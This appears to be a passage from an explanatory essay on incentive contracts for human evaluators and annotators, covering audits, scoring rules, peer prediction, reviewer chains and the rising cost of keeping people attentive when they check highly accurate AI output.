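The rate can't reach exponential speed either, because the contract has to make reading 90% better for the evaluator than reading 89%. Checks distinguish such similar effort levels only slowly, with information that grows in proportion to *n*. When effort comes in a few widely spaced levels, the principal never has to make such a fine distinction.

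### Which result applies?

Real effort is surely closer to continuous, as Liu and colleagues argue. Even if it came in steps of ten percentage points, 100 of the checks above would estimate it with a standard deviation of about nine points, so neighbouring steps would still be hard to tell apart. The exponential speed would appear only with several hundred checks.

Besides risk aversion and limits on pay, their theorems assume that effort is the same on every item, that the checks are independent, and that the range of pay is wide enough to compensate any level of effort. In them, the first-best *η* is strictly between 0 and 1, so they don't cover a company that wants every item read. Liu, Cai and colleagues extend the binary rate to bonuses based on the maximum-likelihood estimate of effort, for a much wider class of checks.

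The form of the check matters more for a rate than for a bonus, because for a rate *I* enters without the square root. Suppose a company replaces the check in the example with agreement with an expert on items where attentive people, experts included, split 70 to 30. Then *k* falls to 0.16 and *I* to 0.026, and the company needs about 51 times as many checks for the same term. In simulations by Liu and colleagues, repeated items usually left a smaller gap than expert checks, most clearly on the dataset with the most close calls. They assumed that careful annotators contradict themselves on only 1% of repeated items, which seems optimistic for close calls, but they report the same pattern with other values.

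The ranking also changes if the principal doesn't fix the number of checks in advance. In *Optimal Monitoring Design*, Georgiadis and Szentes (2020) let her buy signals one at a time and decide when to stop. Even though effort is continuous and the agent is risk-averse, the best contract is a single bonus under certain conditions on the agent's utility. The principal keeps a running tally of how far the results are above or below what the target effort would produce. She stops when the tally reaches an upper or lower limit, and pays the bonus only if it reaches the upper one. A doubtful result therefore leads to more checks instead of the narrow pass or fail that a fixed test would give. They note that if she must fix the amount of checking in advance, the best contract is unlikely to have only two payments.

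Finally, a rate is a poor choice when the problem is rent. For the risk-neutral evaluator with a pay floor of zero and no outside option, a rate worth 5 dollars for a full score costs 4.50 dollars on average however many items the principal audits, compared with 2.11 dollars for the five-audit bonus. Frick and colleagues find that even when the pay floor is so high that the participation constraint cannot bind, bonuses still converge fastest if there are finitely many effort levels, though more slowly than before. So a demanding bonus is probably better for poorly paid pieceworkers, while a rate suits people with good alternatives and a steady dislike of risk.

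### When each check costs money

So far we have assumed that audits are free. When they cost money, a principal who hires a risk-neutral evaluator with a pay floor can compare the cost of another audit with the amount it saves.

| Audited items, all of which must match | Average pay | Saved by the last audit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.50 | – |
| 2 | 2.89 | 1.61 |
| 3 | 2.41 | 0.48 |
| 4 | 2.21 | 0.20 |
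| 5 | 2.11 | 0.10 |
| 6 | 2.06 | 0.05 |

If an audit costs 25 cents, she should plan three audits. She can do slightly better by auditing one item at a time and stopping at the first mismatch, since a single mismatch forfeits the bonus. A fourth audit would then happen only 73% of the time and cost 18 cents on average, so it is barely worth adding.

For the square-root evaluator on a rate, the premium is about 75 cents divided by *n*. The total cost of the premium and the checks is lowest when the two are equal. At 1 cent a check, that means about nine checks, or about 87 if the job and its pay were a hundred times as large. A company that pays by the batch may therefore always use far fewer checks than the theorems were designed for. Frick and colleagues similarly worry that every contract may already be close to the first-best when *n* is large enough for their results to apply. They respond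 with an example in which lenient bonuses clearly outperform linear pay at moderate *n*, but that example has only two levels of effort.

The principal can also audit only some batches. If she audits one batch in ten and pays only when an audited item matches, the bonus must rise from 5 dollars to 50. Average pay stays at 4.50 dollars, but she spends a tenth as much on audits. If she audited one batch in a hundred, she could check 20 items each time and pay 1,645 dollars for a perfect score. Average pay would then be almost exactly 2 dollars a batch, and audits at 25 cents an item would add only 5 cents. A careful evaluator would earn the bonus about once in 820 batches.

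In *Clause for Concern*, Garbuz, Procaccia and colleagues prove that a principal who can commit to inspecting at random has no best contract whenever motivating the agent requires paid inspections. In their model, the principal sees one signal for free and can pay for a second signal, the agent is risk-neutral, and payments can't be negative. The principal can always save money by inspecting less often and raising the payment. Her total cost can get as close as she likes to what it would be if inspections were free, but only with payments that grow without limit and are almost never made. Garbuz and colleagues call such contracts impractical and point out that even slightly risk-averse agents would be put off by them.

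For the square-root evaluator, with one audited item per batch, the risk premium is 56 cents divided by the share of batches audited, so auditing fewer batches saves on audits but raises the premium. If an audit costs less than 56 cents, the principal should audit every batch. If it costs a dollar, she should audit three batches in four, for a total of $1.50 in premium and audits, compared with $1.56 if she audited them all.

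### Will she really inspect?

Rare inspections encourage careful work only if the evaluator believes they will happen. But once the work is finished, a principal who trusts her contract knows the work was careful and may prefer to save the inspection fee. Garbuz and colleagues therefore study two restrictions, one where the principal can't commit to how often she inspects and one where an inspection can never raise pay. Each restriction guarantees that a best contract exists.

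In the numerical example, the agent can do proper work at a cost of 1 or take one of two free shortcuts. After proper work, the free signal and the second opinion are each good 60% of the time. One shortcut lowers that probability to 50% for the free signal, and the other lowers it to 40% for the second opinion. Each inspection costs the principal 1.

| Inspection after a good first signal | Pay if inspected and good | Pay if not inspected | Total expected cost |
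|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 16.67 | – | 6.600 |
| 62.5% of the time, inspection can't raise pay | 13.33 | 13.33 | 6.375 |
| 52.5% of the time, no commitment | 15.88 | 10.53 | 6.315 |

Average pay is 6 in every row, so the whole difference in cost comes from inspections. The 52.5% in the last row is believable because the principal is indifferent between inspecting and not inspecting. An inspection costs her 1 and leads to average pay of 9.53, for a total of 10.53, which is also what she pays if she skips it.

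Sometimes inspection isn't worth paying for. Garbuz and colleagues give a case where work is worth 2 to the principal and costs the agent 1, but the principal must pay 1 for an inspection to find out whether the work was done. The inspection fee uses up the whole gain, although both sides would profit from the work if the principal could observe it for free.

A principal may also inspect to learn how common carelessness currently is. *Data-Driven Monitoring and Deterrence in a Changing Environment* (2024) finds that inspections made partly for this purpose can deter misconduct, but only if agents don't see the inspection record. Agents who see it adjust their behaviour until she has nothing left to learn from extra inspections. A platform that shows annotators every past audit result might therefore lose some deterrence.

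Garbuz and colleagues prove that working out which results deserve a second opinion is NP-hard in general, which means that nobody knows a method that is fast on every large case. The difficulty arises when there are many shortcuts and each can be detected only after certain first signals. The principal then has to find the smallest set of signals whose inspection catches every shortcut, which is a well-known hard problem. With a handful of shortcuts, a computer can find the best contract quickly, because the principal never needs to inspect after more signals than there are shortcuts. For annotation, where the main temptations are guessing, skimming and using a quick rule, computation shouldn't be an obstacle. Garbuz and colleagues leave open the case of three or more opinions.

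### How finely to grade

A company may already have plenty of data on an evaluator, such as timings, edits and written comments, and pay mainly to turn it into a rating. In *Optimal Incentive Contract with Endogenous Monitoring Technology*, Li and Yang (2018) let the principal choose how many ratings to use and which data go into each, at a cost that rises with the amount of information in the rating. Their agent is risk-averse, either careful or careless, and can't receive negative pay. The best system ranks the data by likelihood ratio, divides the ranking into intervals, and pays more for higher intervals. When processing gets cheaper, ratings carry more information and average pay falls.

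Using more than two ratings can save little. In one of their examples, the agent has square-root utility and an effort cost of *c* in units of utility. Their formulas give an average wage of 27*c*² with two ratings, 25*c*² with three, and 24*c*² with unlimited ratings. A plain bonus, which uses two ratings, is thus only 12.5% more expensive than the finest possible scheme, and a third rating removes two thirds of that difference. Only a third of careful workers receive the higher of the two ratings. This standard is much stricter than the lenient pass marks of Frick and colleagues because the agent in this example has no outside option and the principal is trying to limit rent.

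Li and Yang find that the principal should rate people together if rating them separately is too expensive. With two evaluators and only two possible ratings, she either rewards them as a team or holds a contest between them. If one person does several tasks, she should spend more on assessing the tasks that person is more inclined to neglect. Li and Yang say their cost function may not suit the cost of running new experiments, so the model fits software that grades existing records better than it fits buying more audits.

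### Who checks the checker?

In all these contracts, the quality of the check is given. Garbuz and colleagues, for example, model a second opinion as a draw from a known distribution at a fixed price, so the inspector never shirks. But the effort of an expert who relabels items is also hidden, and the expert is as tempted to shirk as the annotator. Liu and colleagues mention the problem of assessing the expert but don't model it.

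Careless auditing weakens the incentives of everyone below the auditor. If the auditor in the running example reads only a share *a* of the audited items and flips a coin for the rest, the smallest bonus that motivates the annotator rises from 5 dollars to 5 ÷ *a* dollars. If the auditor reads half the items, that bonus doubles to 10 dollars.

A second auditor can check the first, and each added layer requires much less labelling than the one before. Suppose annotators produce 10,000 labels, an auditor relabels one in 20, and a second auditor relabels one in 20 of those. The first auditor relabels 500 items and the second relabels 25, which adds 5.25% to the total labelling. Twenty-five checks may well be enough to motivate the first auditor. In the square-root example with a rate, they add about 0.2% to pay, and this percentage stays the same when the job, the pay and the outside option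 all grow in proportion.

Still, the last person in the chain has to be careful for some reason other than an audit. The principal can fill this role, because she bears the loss if the labels are bad and can manage to read 25 items. Repeated items need no expert, but they don't catch annotators who follow a quick rule. An answer key for gold questions is probably the best place to end the chain. Several people can check a hundred questions far more thoroughly than anyone could check ordinary labels, and the company can reuse the questions, spreading the cost over every batch it audits, until annotators start to recognise them.

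## Can one contract buy both effort and an honest report?

An evaluator who does the work carefully may still report it dishonestly. Someone who has read both answers and prefers the second may mark the first if that label is more likely to earn the bonus. The principal therefore needs a contract that makes it worthwhile for evaluators both to do the work and to report their findings honestly.

In the running example, the 5-dollar bonus buys both effort and an honest report. After careful reading, the evaluator is 90% sure of one side. Reporting that side earns 4.50 dollars on average and reporting the other earns 50 cents, so the evaluator earns more by being honest and the principal pays nothing extra for it. The problem gets harder when she also wants to know how sure the evaluator is, and much harder when nobody ever learns the right answer.

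### When the truth comes out later

Suppose the evaluator reports a probability that the first answer is better, and the principal later learns whether it was. A scoring rule sets the pay for each combination of report and truth. The rule is proper if, whatever evaluators believe, they earn the most on average by reporting exactly that belief. Paying 10 dollars times the probability given to the right answer is not proper. Someone who is 90% sure would earn 8.20 dollars on average by saying so and 9 dollars by claiming to be certain. The quadratic rule is proper. It pays

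> *M* × (1 − error²)

where *M* is a scale in dollars and the error is the gap between the reported probability and the truth, which counts as 1 if the first answer is better and 0 if it isn't.

A scoring rule works like a menu. Each report selects a pair of payments, one for each possible truth, and evaluators choose the pair that suits their belief. *Contracts with Information Acquisition, via Scoring Rules* (2022) uses this link to look for the cheapest contract that gets an agent to gather information. Write *u*(*b*) for the average pay of someone who holds belief *b* and reports it honestly. Under any proper rule, *u* is convex, meaning that its graph is straight or curves upwards. Care is worthwhile if

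> average of *u*(belief after care) − *u*(belief before care) ≥ *c*

In the running example, careful evaluation moves the evaluator's belief from 0.5 to either 0.9 or 0.1, equally often. If the graph of *u* were a straight line, these moves would cancel out and the evaluator would earn nothing extra, on average, by taking care. The graph must therefore curve enough that the average gain from these moves compensates the evaluator for the effort.

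| | Average pay at a belief of 0.5 | Average pay after care | Gain from care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic rule, *M* = 12.50 | 9.375 | 11.375 | 2.00 |
| 5 dollars for naming the right side | 2.50 | 4.50 | 2.00 |

The quadratic rule is expensive because it pays guessers well. A guesser who honestly reports 50% gets 9.375 dollars for certain, and the principal has to pay a careful evaluator 2 dollars more than that on average. She could allow only reports between 10% and 90% and cut every payment by 2.375 dollars, but the average would still be 9 dollars. Under the 5-dollar bonus, the graph of *u* is a V with its lowest point at 0.5, which is a guesser's belief. No proper rule is cheaper here if pay can't fall below zero. A guesser can always claim the same confidence as a careful evaluator and be right half the time, so being right must pay at least 5 dollars more than being wrong. Careful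 evaluators are right 90% of the time, so they must earn at least 4.50 dollars on average.

Li, Hartline and colleagues (2020) prove a general version in *Optimization of Scoring Rules*. They look for the proper rule, with scores between 0 and 1, that gives the largest gain from effort when effort is all or nothing. The best rule is always V-shaped, with its tip at the belief people hold before they look. If that belief is 80% for the first answer, the rule pays four times as much for being right about the second, so picking the favourite without reading has no advantage.

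They also show that when the best rule gives a gain of *g*, the quadratic rule can give as little as *g*². The running example is this worst case, with a gain of 0.4 from the best rule and 0.16 from the quadratic rule. If care moved the belief only from 0.5 to 0.6, the bonus would cost 12 dollars on average and the quadratic rule 152.

However, the principal can use the quadratic rule without knowing what people believe beforehand. Li and colleagues prove that no other rule chosen without this knowledge has a worst-case gain more than 32 times as large. The V also loses information, since someone who is 60% sure can give the same report as someone who is 90% sure. The principal can combine the two rules. A bonus of $4.90 plus a quadratic score worth up to 25 cents costs $4.64 on average and makes an exact report strictly best. But the incentive to be exact is tiny, since someone who is 90%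 sure loses a quarter of a cent by claiming certainty.

### Scoring a whole review

Many evaluations have several parts. In a ten-part rubric, for example, careful reading might settle each part with probability one in ten and otherwise leave it at 50-50. If the principal scores every part and pays in proportion to the average score, care raises the expected score by only 0.05. She then needs a full-score payment of 40 dollars to motivate 2 dollars of effort, and she pays 22 dollars on average. If she instead lets reviewers choose one part after reading and scores only that part, a careful reviewer has a 65% chance of being certain about at least one. The full-score payment falls to 6.14 dollars and the average payment to 5.07 dollars. Li and colleagues prove that the advantage of letting reviewers choose can grow in proportion to the number of parts.

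This approach works only if the reviewer must read either everything or nothing. A reviewer who can read part by part would stop at the first part they could settle. *Optimal Scoring Rules for Multi-dimensional Effort* (2022) covers that case with rules that pay only if the reviewer gets several answers right, much like the five-audit contract.

### If the principal doesn't know how the expert learns

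A V-shaped scoring rule gives someone who is already 90% sure little reason to look further, because another look raises their expected payment only if it might change which side they choose. So the best rule changes when experts can keep refining their beliefs. *Optimal Forecasting Incentives* (Osband, 1989) studies a forecaster who can buy more precision at a constant price per unit, when the principal can verify neither the price nor the precision. According to Li and colleagues, the best rule under Osband's constraints is quadratic. Osband also finds that making forecasters compete tends to be worth much more than letting them sort themselves by expertise. *Binary Scoring Rules that Incentivize Precision* (Neyman, Noarov and Weinberg, 2021) constructs an index of how strongly a rule rewards precision and finds the one rule that maximises it.

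These results assume that the principal knows roughly what the expert can do. Carroll (2019), in *Robust incentives for information acquisition*, considers a principal who knows only some of the expert's ways of learning and wants the contract that gives her the most in the worst case. Under quite general conditions, her best contract lets the expert pick from a limited set of decisions and pays a fixed share of what the chosen decision turns out to be worth.

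The running example shows why limiting the choices can help. Suppose the company could also discard a pair, which is worth 60% as much as a correct label. An expert who was paid a fixed share and hadn't read anything would always discard. To make reading worthwhile, the share for a correct label would have to be worth 6.67 dollars, for an average payment of 6 dollars. Without the discard option, the share only has to be worth 5 dollars, and the average payment is back to 4.50 dollars.

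Shao and Fang (2025), in *Incentivizing Truth Exploration and Honest Reporting*, assume that an investigation either finds the truth or finds nothing. They prove that if the principal later learns the truth, it is optimal to pay only for a report that matches it. Their model reproduces the running example if careful reading finds the truth 80% of the time and the evaluator guesses the rest of the time. But it doesn't let the evaluator report finding nothing. In the example, the principal could add that option without raising her expected payment by paying 2.50 dollars for it, which is what a guess earns on average. If she sees only noisy feedback, Shao and Fang can guarantee only an approximately optimal contract.

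### Findings that the evaluator can hide

In longer investigations, an evaluator may learn something halfway through that the principal would like to know. Suppose a tester searches a program for a security hole, and each day of searching costs the tester 200 dollars of effort. If the program has a serious weakness, a day's work demonstrates it with probability 0.4. If the program has no serious weakness, the probability of demonstrating anything is 0.1. When the tester thinks the two cases are equally likely, a success bonus of 800 dollars is just enough to make a day's search worthwhile. Once a suspicious crash has convinced the tester that the weakness is real, 500 dollars is enough.

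The principal would like to cut the bonus when the tester reports the crash. But then a tester who reports it would earn only enough to cover the cost of effort, while one who keeps quiet would earn 120 dollars a day more than that. Li (2026), in *Contracting for Experimentation with Private Findings*, shows that with risk-neutral parties and no negative pay, the principal gains nothing by letting pay depend on such reports. An optimal contract sets the bonus for success at each date in advance. The bonus is high and rises during a research stage, then drops to a level at which only an agent with a finding keeps working. It rises because an early finding is worth more to the agent, who can then work for several high bonuses knowing that the project is promising. That prospect helps motivate early work, and later bonuses have to be higher to make up for its loss.

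Making findings verifiable would not help, because the agent is tempted to hide good news, and proof only prevents faking it. The result requires that both sides can see a success and that a finding is conclusive. If the agent could hide success too, rising bonuses would give it a reason to delay announcing one. Li has no general solution for inconclusive findings, but proves that the fixed schedule is close to optimal when they are nearly conclusive.

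### When the truth never comes out

Sometimes the principal observes only a noisy signal of the truth. *Expert Incentives under Partially Contractible States* (2025) works out which incentives she can still provide, and at what cost. If the answer key in the running example were wrong one time in ten, a careful evaluator would match it with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. The smallest bonus would rise from 5 to 6.25 dollars, and average pay would rise from 4.50 to 5.125 dollars.

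A second careful evaluator is this kind of noisy key. The principal can give two people the same item and pay each 6.25 dollars if they agree. Two careful evaluators agree 82% of the time, while a careful one and a guesser agree half the time. If one evaluator is careful, care is therefore just worth its cost to the other. This makes both being careful a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither can gain by changing their own behaviour alone. Using contracts that compare evaluators with each other is called peer prediction.

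The calculation assumes that the two people make their mistakes independently. The contract also has another equilibrium, in which both people always pick the first answer. They always agree, so each collects $6.25 for no effort, while careful evaluators keep an average of only $3.125 after the cost of effort. A person who started reading would agree with the other only half the time, so neither has a reason to start. A larger bonus doesn't fix this, because the lazy pair would still collect it more often than a careful pair, who sometimes disagree.

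Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, remove this advantage by also using labels on other items. In the simplest version, Ann and Ben both label item 1, Ann also labels item 2, and Ben also labels item 3. Ann scores a point if their labels on item 1 agree, and loses a point if her label on item 2 matches Ben's on item 3. Those last two labels concern different items, so a match between them reflects only how often each person uses each label.

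If both always pick the first answer, Ann's score is 1 − 1 = 0. If they flip coins, it is 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 on average. If both are careful, it is 0.82 − 0.5 = 0.32. In general, when both are right with probability *p*, the average score is

> 2 × (2*p* − 1)² × P(first is better) × P(second is better)

(The printed formula omits the 2.) The score can be negative, so paying $6.25 per point can result in fines. Dasgupta and Ghosh suggest adding one point to every score to avoid them.

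| Contract | Average pay if all are careful | Less effort | Pay if all pick the first answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 dollars for matching the key | 4.50 | 2.50 | 2.50 |
| 6.25 dollars for agreement | 5.125 | 3.125 | 6.25 |
| 6.25 dollars a point, with fines | 2.00 | 0 | 0 |
| The same plus a free point | 8.25 | 6.25 | 6.25 |

In the last two rows, raising the rate even slightly makes everyone strictly better off when all are careful than when all are lazy. Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that no equilibrium pays more than the careful one, as long as people can't tell the items apart before looking at them. But without fines, the principal pays $3.125 more per label than under plain agreement.

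Everyone being lazy is still an equilibrium, because one person who starts reading gains nothing if the others don't. Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that a few trusted raters remove this equilibrium, however few they are and even if the principal doesn't know who they are, provided the rate per point is high enough. That rate can be very high. If one partner in a hundred is trustworthy, a lone careful evaluator scores only 0.0032 on average, so the principal would have to pay 625 dollars a point to make careful work worthwhile. At 12.50 dollars a point, half of all partners would have to be careful before the rest had a reason to be.

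The theorem also assumes that labels made without effort are unrelated to the item, so a quick rule such as "pick the longer answer" causes trouble, as it does with repeated items. Two people using that rule always agree on the same item but only half the time on different ones, so they score 0.5, compared with 0.32 for careful work. If the longer answer is right 65% of the time, careful work scores higher than the rule only when at least about two thirds of partners are careful, whatever the rate. Gold questions would help. AI evaluators with correlated errors could cause the same problem without anyone intending it.

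### Agreement about preferences

Later work relaxes other assumptions of the 2013 model, which had only two labels. *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (Parkes and co-authors, 2016) extends it to any number of labels. In its mechanism, no equilibrium pays more than honest reporting, and every strategy of reporting without doing the work pays strictly less. *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports* (Frongillo, Kash and Monroe, 2025) lets evaluators observe degrees of quality but report only good or bad. Evaluators then also choose the threshold between the two, and for several well-known mechanisms, most of the equilibria that theorists had relied on disappear.

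Zhang, Pennock and colleagues (2025), in *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction*, point out that without strong assumptions, no existing mechanism keeps honesty optimal for everyone who prefers higher scores. The usual guarantees concern average scores, so they can fail when people are risk-averse or when a platform pays a bonus only for scores above a pass mark. Zhang and colleagues propose a mechanism that gives the stronger guarantee when there are two possible observations.

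With preference labels, paying for agreement can reward lying. If 70% of annotators prefer one answer, an annotator who prefers the other and knows the split will agree with a random colleague 30% of the time by being honest and 70% of the time by lying. *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement* (2026) proposes paying people for agreeing on the pairwise comparisons implied by their rankings. It rules out this problem by assuming that each honest comparison is more likely to agree with a colleague's than to disagree, even given everything the annotator privately knows. This assumption fails for people who know that their tastes are unusual, and their honest labels would add the most to the data.

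*Mechanism Design for Alignment via Human Feedback* (Manyika, Wooldridge and Gan, 2025) studies language model annotators who choose both how much effort to make and whether to report truthfully. It makes the same assumptions about preferences that companies make when they train reward models. It defines three properties that a good mechanism should have, called uninformed equilibrium incompatibility, ω-Bayes-Nash incentive compatibility and effort competitiveness. Judging by the names, the first rules out equilibria in which people label without looking. Manyika, Wooldridge and Gan propose a framework called Acyclic Peer Agreement and "hope to prove" that it has all three properties. Reward models usually assume that one score per answer explains everybody's choices. If annotators belong to groups with opposed tastes, any mechanism that relies on that assumption may misclassify the smaller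 group as careless or dishonest.

### Paying the majority

Chen and Golab (2026), in *A Tunable Incentive Mechanism for Binary Aggregation Without Verification*, study a simpler scheme in which evaluators vote, the majority splits a pool of rewards and the minority splits a pool of penalties. They ask which ratio of rewards to penalties makes it worthwhile for evaluators to report what they observed instead of the label that seemed more likely beforehand.

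Raising the rewards for voting with the majority can discourage evaluators from looking. Suppose eleven evaluators face a 50-50 question. Five give the same default answer without looking, while the other six look and are right 55% of the time. The five need only one more vote to win, so they are in the majority 98% of the time, compared with 52% for someone who looks. Larger rewards then favour not looking, but smaller ones don't cover the penalties that honest evaluators incur, so no ratio of reward to penalty works. A workable ratio does exist if three evaluators look and are right 85% of the time, while two don't look. Those who look are then in the majority 81% of the time, compared with 69% for those who don't.

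Chen and Golab assume that most people look and that everyone who doesn't look follows the same default rule. Their results don't rule out an outcome in which nobody looks, everyone gives the default answer, and they share the whole reward.

### Workers who monitor each other

In *Incentives for Spot Market Labor When Output is Unverifiable*, Bohren and Kravitz (2013) calculate the cost of hiring duplicate workers as monitors. In their example, a firm needs people to check images, 5% of which are obscene. Looking at an image always reveals whether it is obscene, but costs the worker the equivalent of 2 cents in effort.

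If the firm could impose fines, it would pay barely more than 2 cents an image, because it could hire a second worker only occasionally and fine the first heavily for any disagreement. Without fines, it has to pay each worker 40 cents an image, because someone who approves everything still agrees with a careful colleague 95% of the time, and looking at the image raises the chance of agreement by only 5 percentage points. Two workers therefore cost 80 cents an image. The firm can reduce this cost by giving each worker ten images and paying only if every duplicated label matches. If all ten are duplicated, someone who approves everything gets paid only 60% of the time, and the cost falls to just below 10 cents an image.

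This arrangement needs no auditor at the top of a chain, because each worker monitors the other. But two workers who both approve everything would still be paid. The example also assumes that careful workers make no mistakes. If they misjudge 1% of images, the wage for a single image rises from 40 to 51 cents. If they misjudge 5%, a careful worker agrees with another careful worker 90.5% of the time, and just as often with a worker who approves everything. Care then no longer raises the chance of agreement, so no bonus for agreement can motivate workers to be careful.

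### When later reviewers change the report

The evaluators in these schemes work separately. In many organisations, the second person instead sees the first person's report and may correct it, and the principal can pay only on the record that remains. Ye (2026), in *Washed Out by the Crowd*, studies an analyst whose report passes through a series of reviewers. Let *S* be the probability that a correct first report leads to a correct final one, and *R* the probability that review repairs a mistaken first report. With the running example's pass rates of 0.9 and 0.5, care raises the chance of a correct final report by

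> 0.4 × (*S* − *R*)

and the chance that the first and final reports agree by

> 0.4 × (*S* + *R* − 1)

The table shows the smallest bonus that repays 2 dollars of effort. *S* is 1 in the first row and 0.95 in the others.

| Mistakes that reviewers repair | Bonus for a correct final report | Bonus for agreement |
|---|---|---|
| None, they copy every report | 5.00 | no bonus works |
| 20% | 6.67 | 33.33 |
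| 50% | 11.11 | 11.11 |
| 80% | 33.33 | 6.67 |

When both bonuses can work, the bonus for agreement between the first and final reports can be smaller than the bonus for a correct final report if reviewers repair more than half of all mistakes. Good reviewers make the final report correct whether or not the analyst was careful, so rewarding a correct result gives the analyst little reason to take care. A first report that survives their review is also stronger evidence that the analyst was careful.

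The difference grows with the number of reviewers in Ye's main case, where each reviewer sees only the previous report and new evidence of their own. As the chain gets longer, the analyst's care eventually has almost no effect on the final report's accuracy, while agreement becomes steadily more informative. If the first report is so credible that no single piece of evidence can overturn it, everyone copies it and agreement is uninformative.

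A principal who keeps the first report and later learns the truth can avoid the choice. She can base a 5-dollar bonus on a direct comparison of the two, and Ye proves that the reviewers' later actions then add nothing to that comparison. Keeping old versions of reports is therefore an easy way to preserve incentives.

Ye assumes that effort affects the record only through the first report. If reviewers could also see how long the analyst spent or read the working notes, they might treat careful and careless reports differently, and the formulas would no longer hold. Ye also assumes that the analyst cannot choose what to report after investigating. If the analyst could, a bonus for agreement would lead them to try to predict the reviewers' decisions. For example, if reviewers clear nearly every transaction, an analyst who weakly suspects one would do better to clear it.

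## What happens to the price of care when errors are rare?

Many reviewers now check work done by an AI system. On labelling platforms, for example, a model often fills in a label and a person corrects it. If the model is nearly always right, a reviewer who accepts everything without looking will nearly always be right too. A principal who looks only at the final labels can hardly tell this reviewer from a careful one.

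Suppose the AI gets an item wrong with probability *p*. The reviewer chooses an effort *e* between 0 and 1, which costs *e*²/2 dollars, and corrects an AI error with probability *e*. The final answer is then right with probability

> 1 − *p*(1 − *e*)

The principal wants effort of 0.8, so that the reviewer catches four in five AI errors. That effort costs the reviewer 32 cents an item. We assume for now that the reviewer is risk-neutral, has no outside option, and can't be paid less than zero.

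The simplest contract pays *R* dollars for each right answer. Effort raises the chance of a right answer at rate *p*, so its marginal benefit to the reviewer is *Rp* and its marginal cost is *e*. The reviewer therefore chooses *e* = *Rp*, and the principal must set *R* = 0.8 ÷ *p* to get an effort of 0.8.

| AI error rate | Pay for a right answer | Average pay per item | Review is worth buying if an error costs more than | The same if effort were visible |
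|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 8 | 7.84 | 98 | 4 |
| 0.01 | 80 | 79.84 | 9,980 | 40 |
| 0.001 | 800 | 799.84 | about 1 million | 400 |

Almost all of this money pays for items the AI got right, where the reviewer only had to leave the answer alone. At an error rate of 0.01, these items account for $79.20 of the $79.84, and a reviewer who never looks collects the same $79.20. The fourth column grows a hundredfold from row to row because each review costs ten times as much and catches a tenth as many errors.

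Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School named this problem the human-AI contracting paradox in a 2025 paper. People and AI together might do the best work, but keeping the people attentive costs more as the AI improves.

### What organisations may rationally do

According to a summary of the research in Knowledge at Wharton, the school's online magazine, rational leaders may respond by limiting or delaying their use of advanced AI, relying on the AI alone and accepting occasional failures, or choosing a less reliable AI because it keeps people engaged.

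In the example, choosing the worse AI can be the cheapest option. Suppose an error costs 2,000 dollars. With an AI that is wrong 10% of the time, the principal can make full effort worthwhile by paying the reviewer 10 dollars for each right answer. Full effort removes every error, so the total cost is 10 dollars an item. With an AI that is wrong 1% of the time, full effort costs 100 dollars an item, and skipping review costs an average of 20 dollars an item in errors. This result depends on full effort catching every error, which real reviewers rarely manage.

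The Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better* reports another reason not to choose the most accurate model. Alex Moehring studied hundreds of radiologists and found that they did not account for the fact that they and the AI were often looking at the same information. A slightly weaker AI trained on different information could therefore be a better partner.

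Bastani and Cachon also recommend AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and predictably weak at others. This can greatly reduce the cost of review. Suppose the AI is wrong on 1% of items overall, but all its errors fall in a recognisable tenth of them. The error rate within that tenth is 10%, so review costs 7.84 dollars an item there and nothing elsewhere, an average of 78 cents over all items. If the errors could be anywhere, catching just as many would cost 79.84 dollars an item.

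Some evidence from real people supports this approach. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, found that people reduce their effort when the AI's prediction is confident. The best policy in their study let the AI decide those cases and gave people the uncertain ones, along with the AI's prediction. Under this policy, nobody catches the AI's confident mistakes.

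Cachon also suggests making inspection faster or easier. If that halved the cost of every level of effort, accuracy pay in the example would also halve, but it would still grow tenfold each time the error rate fell by a factor of ten.

### How general is the collapse?

Yin, Su and Li prove two theorems about this in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*. In the first, pay rises in proportion to observed accuracy and the reviewer is risk-neutral. Average pay must then be at least

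> *C* ÷ *p*

where *C* depends on the effort the principal wants. The reason is the one in the example. The gain from effort shrinks with *p*, so the reward for accuracy has to grow as 1/*p*, and since pay can't be negative, the principal cannot take any of it back. The theorem also covers contracts that check only a random sample of items. An ordinary gold question is a weak test here, because anyone who accepts the AI's answer passes it whenever the AI is right.

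The second theorem allows any pay rule that rises with accuracy, including bonuses for high scores. For a risk-neutral reviewer, average pay must be at least

> *C* × log(1/*p*)

This lower bound still grows without limit as errors become rarer, but far more slowly. In the example *C* is 0.16, so the bound is 37 cents an item at an error rate of 0.1, 74 cents at 0.01 and $1.11 at 0.001. There may be no actual contract that achieves these bounds.

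The proof requires a single fixed pay rule to motivate the reviewer at every value of *p*. A principal who redesigns the contract as the AI improves can avoid this result. At an error rate of 0.01, she could offer a prize of about $97.50 if all 100 answers in a batch are correct. The reviewer's best choice is then effort of 0.8, which wins the prize 82% of the time, so the principal pays an average of 80 cents an item. At an error rate of 0.001, a prize for 1,000 correct answers also costs an average of 80 cents an item, below the supposed minimum of $1.11.

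In this scheme, the amount of checking grows as errors become rarer. If the principal verifies *m* randomly chosen answers and pays only when all of them are right, average pay per item is about 0.8 ÷ (*pm*), as long as *m* is no larger than 1/*p*. She can keep pay down only by verifying about ten times as many answers whenever the error rate falls tenfold. A large company may be able to afford this, since the batch can be much longer than the list of checked answers. But the reviewer would wait a long time for a single large payment and would lose it over one missed error.

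### Planting errors on purpose

Blockchain designers ran into a similar problem earlier, in systems where strangers perform computations for money and other strangers are supposed to check them. *It Takes Two* (2024) proves that when a checker can only approve or reject, no incentive scheme has a pure-strategy equilibrium in which both sides are honest. If nobody cheats, checkers gain nothing from the effort of checking, but once they stop, the strangers doing the computations can profit by cheating.

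A capped reward for catching errors doesn't solve this. *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* (2024) points out that, whatever the cap, errors can become so rare that the expected reward no longer covers the cost of checking. In the example, a reward of 80 dollars per corrected error buys effort of 0.8 when the AI is wrong 1% of the time, but only 0.08 when it is wrong 0.1% of the time.

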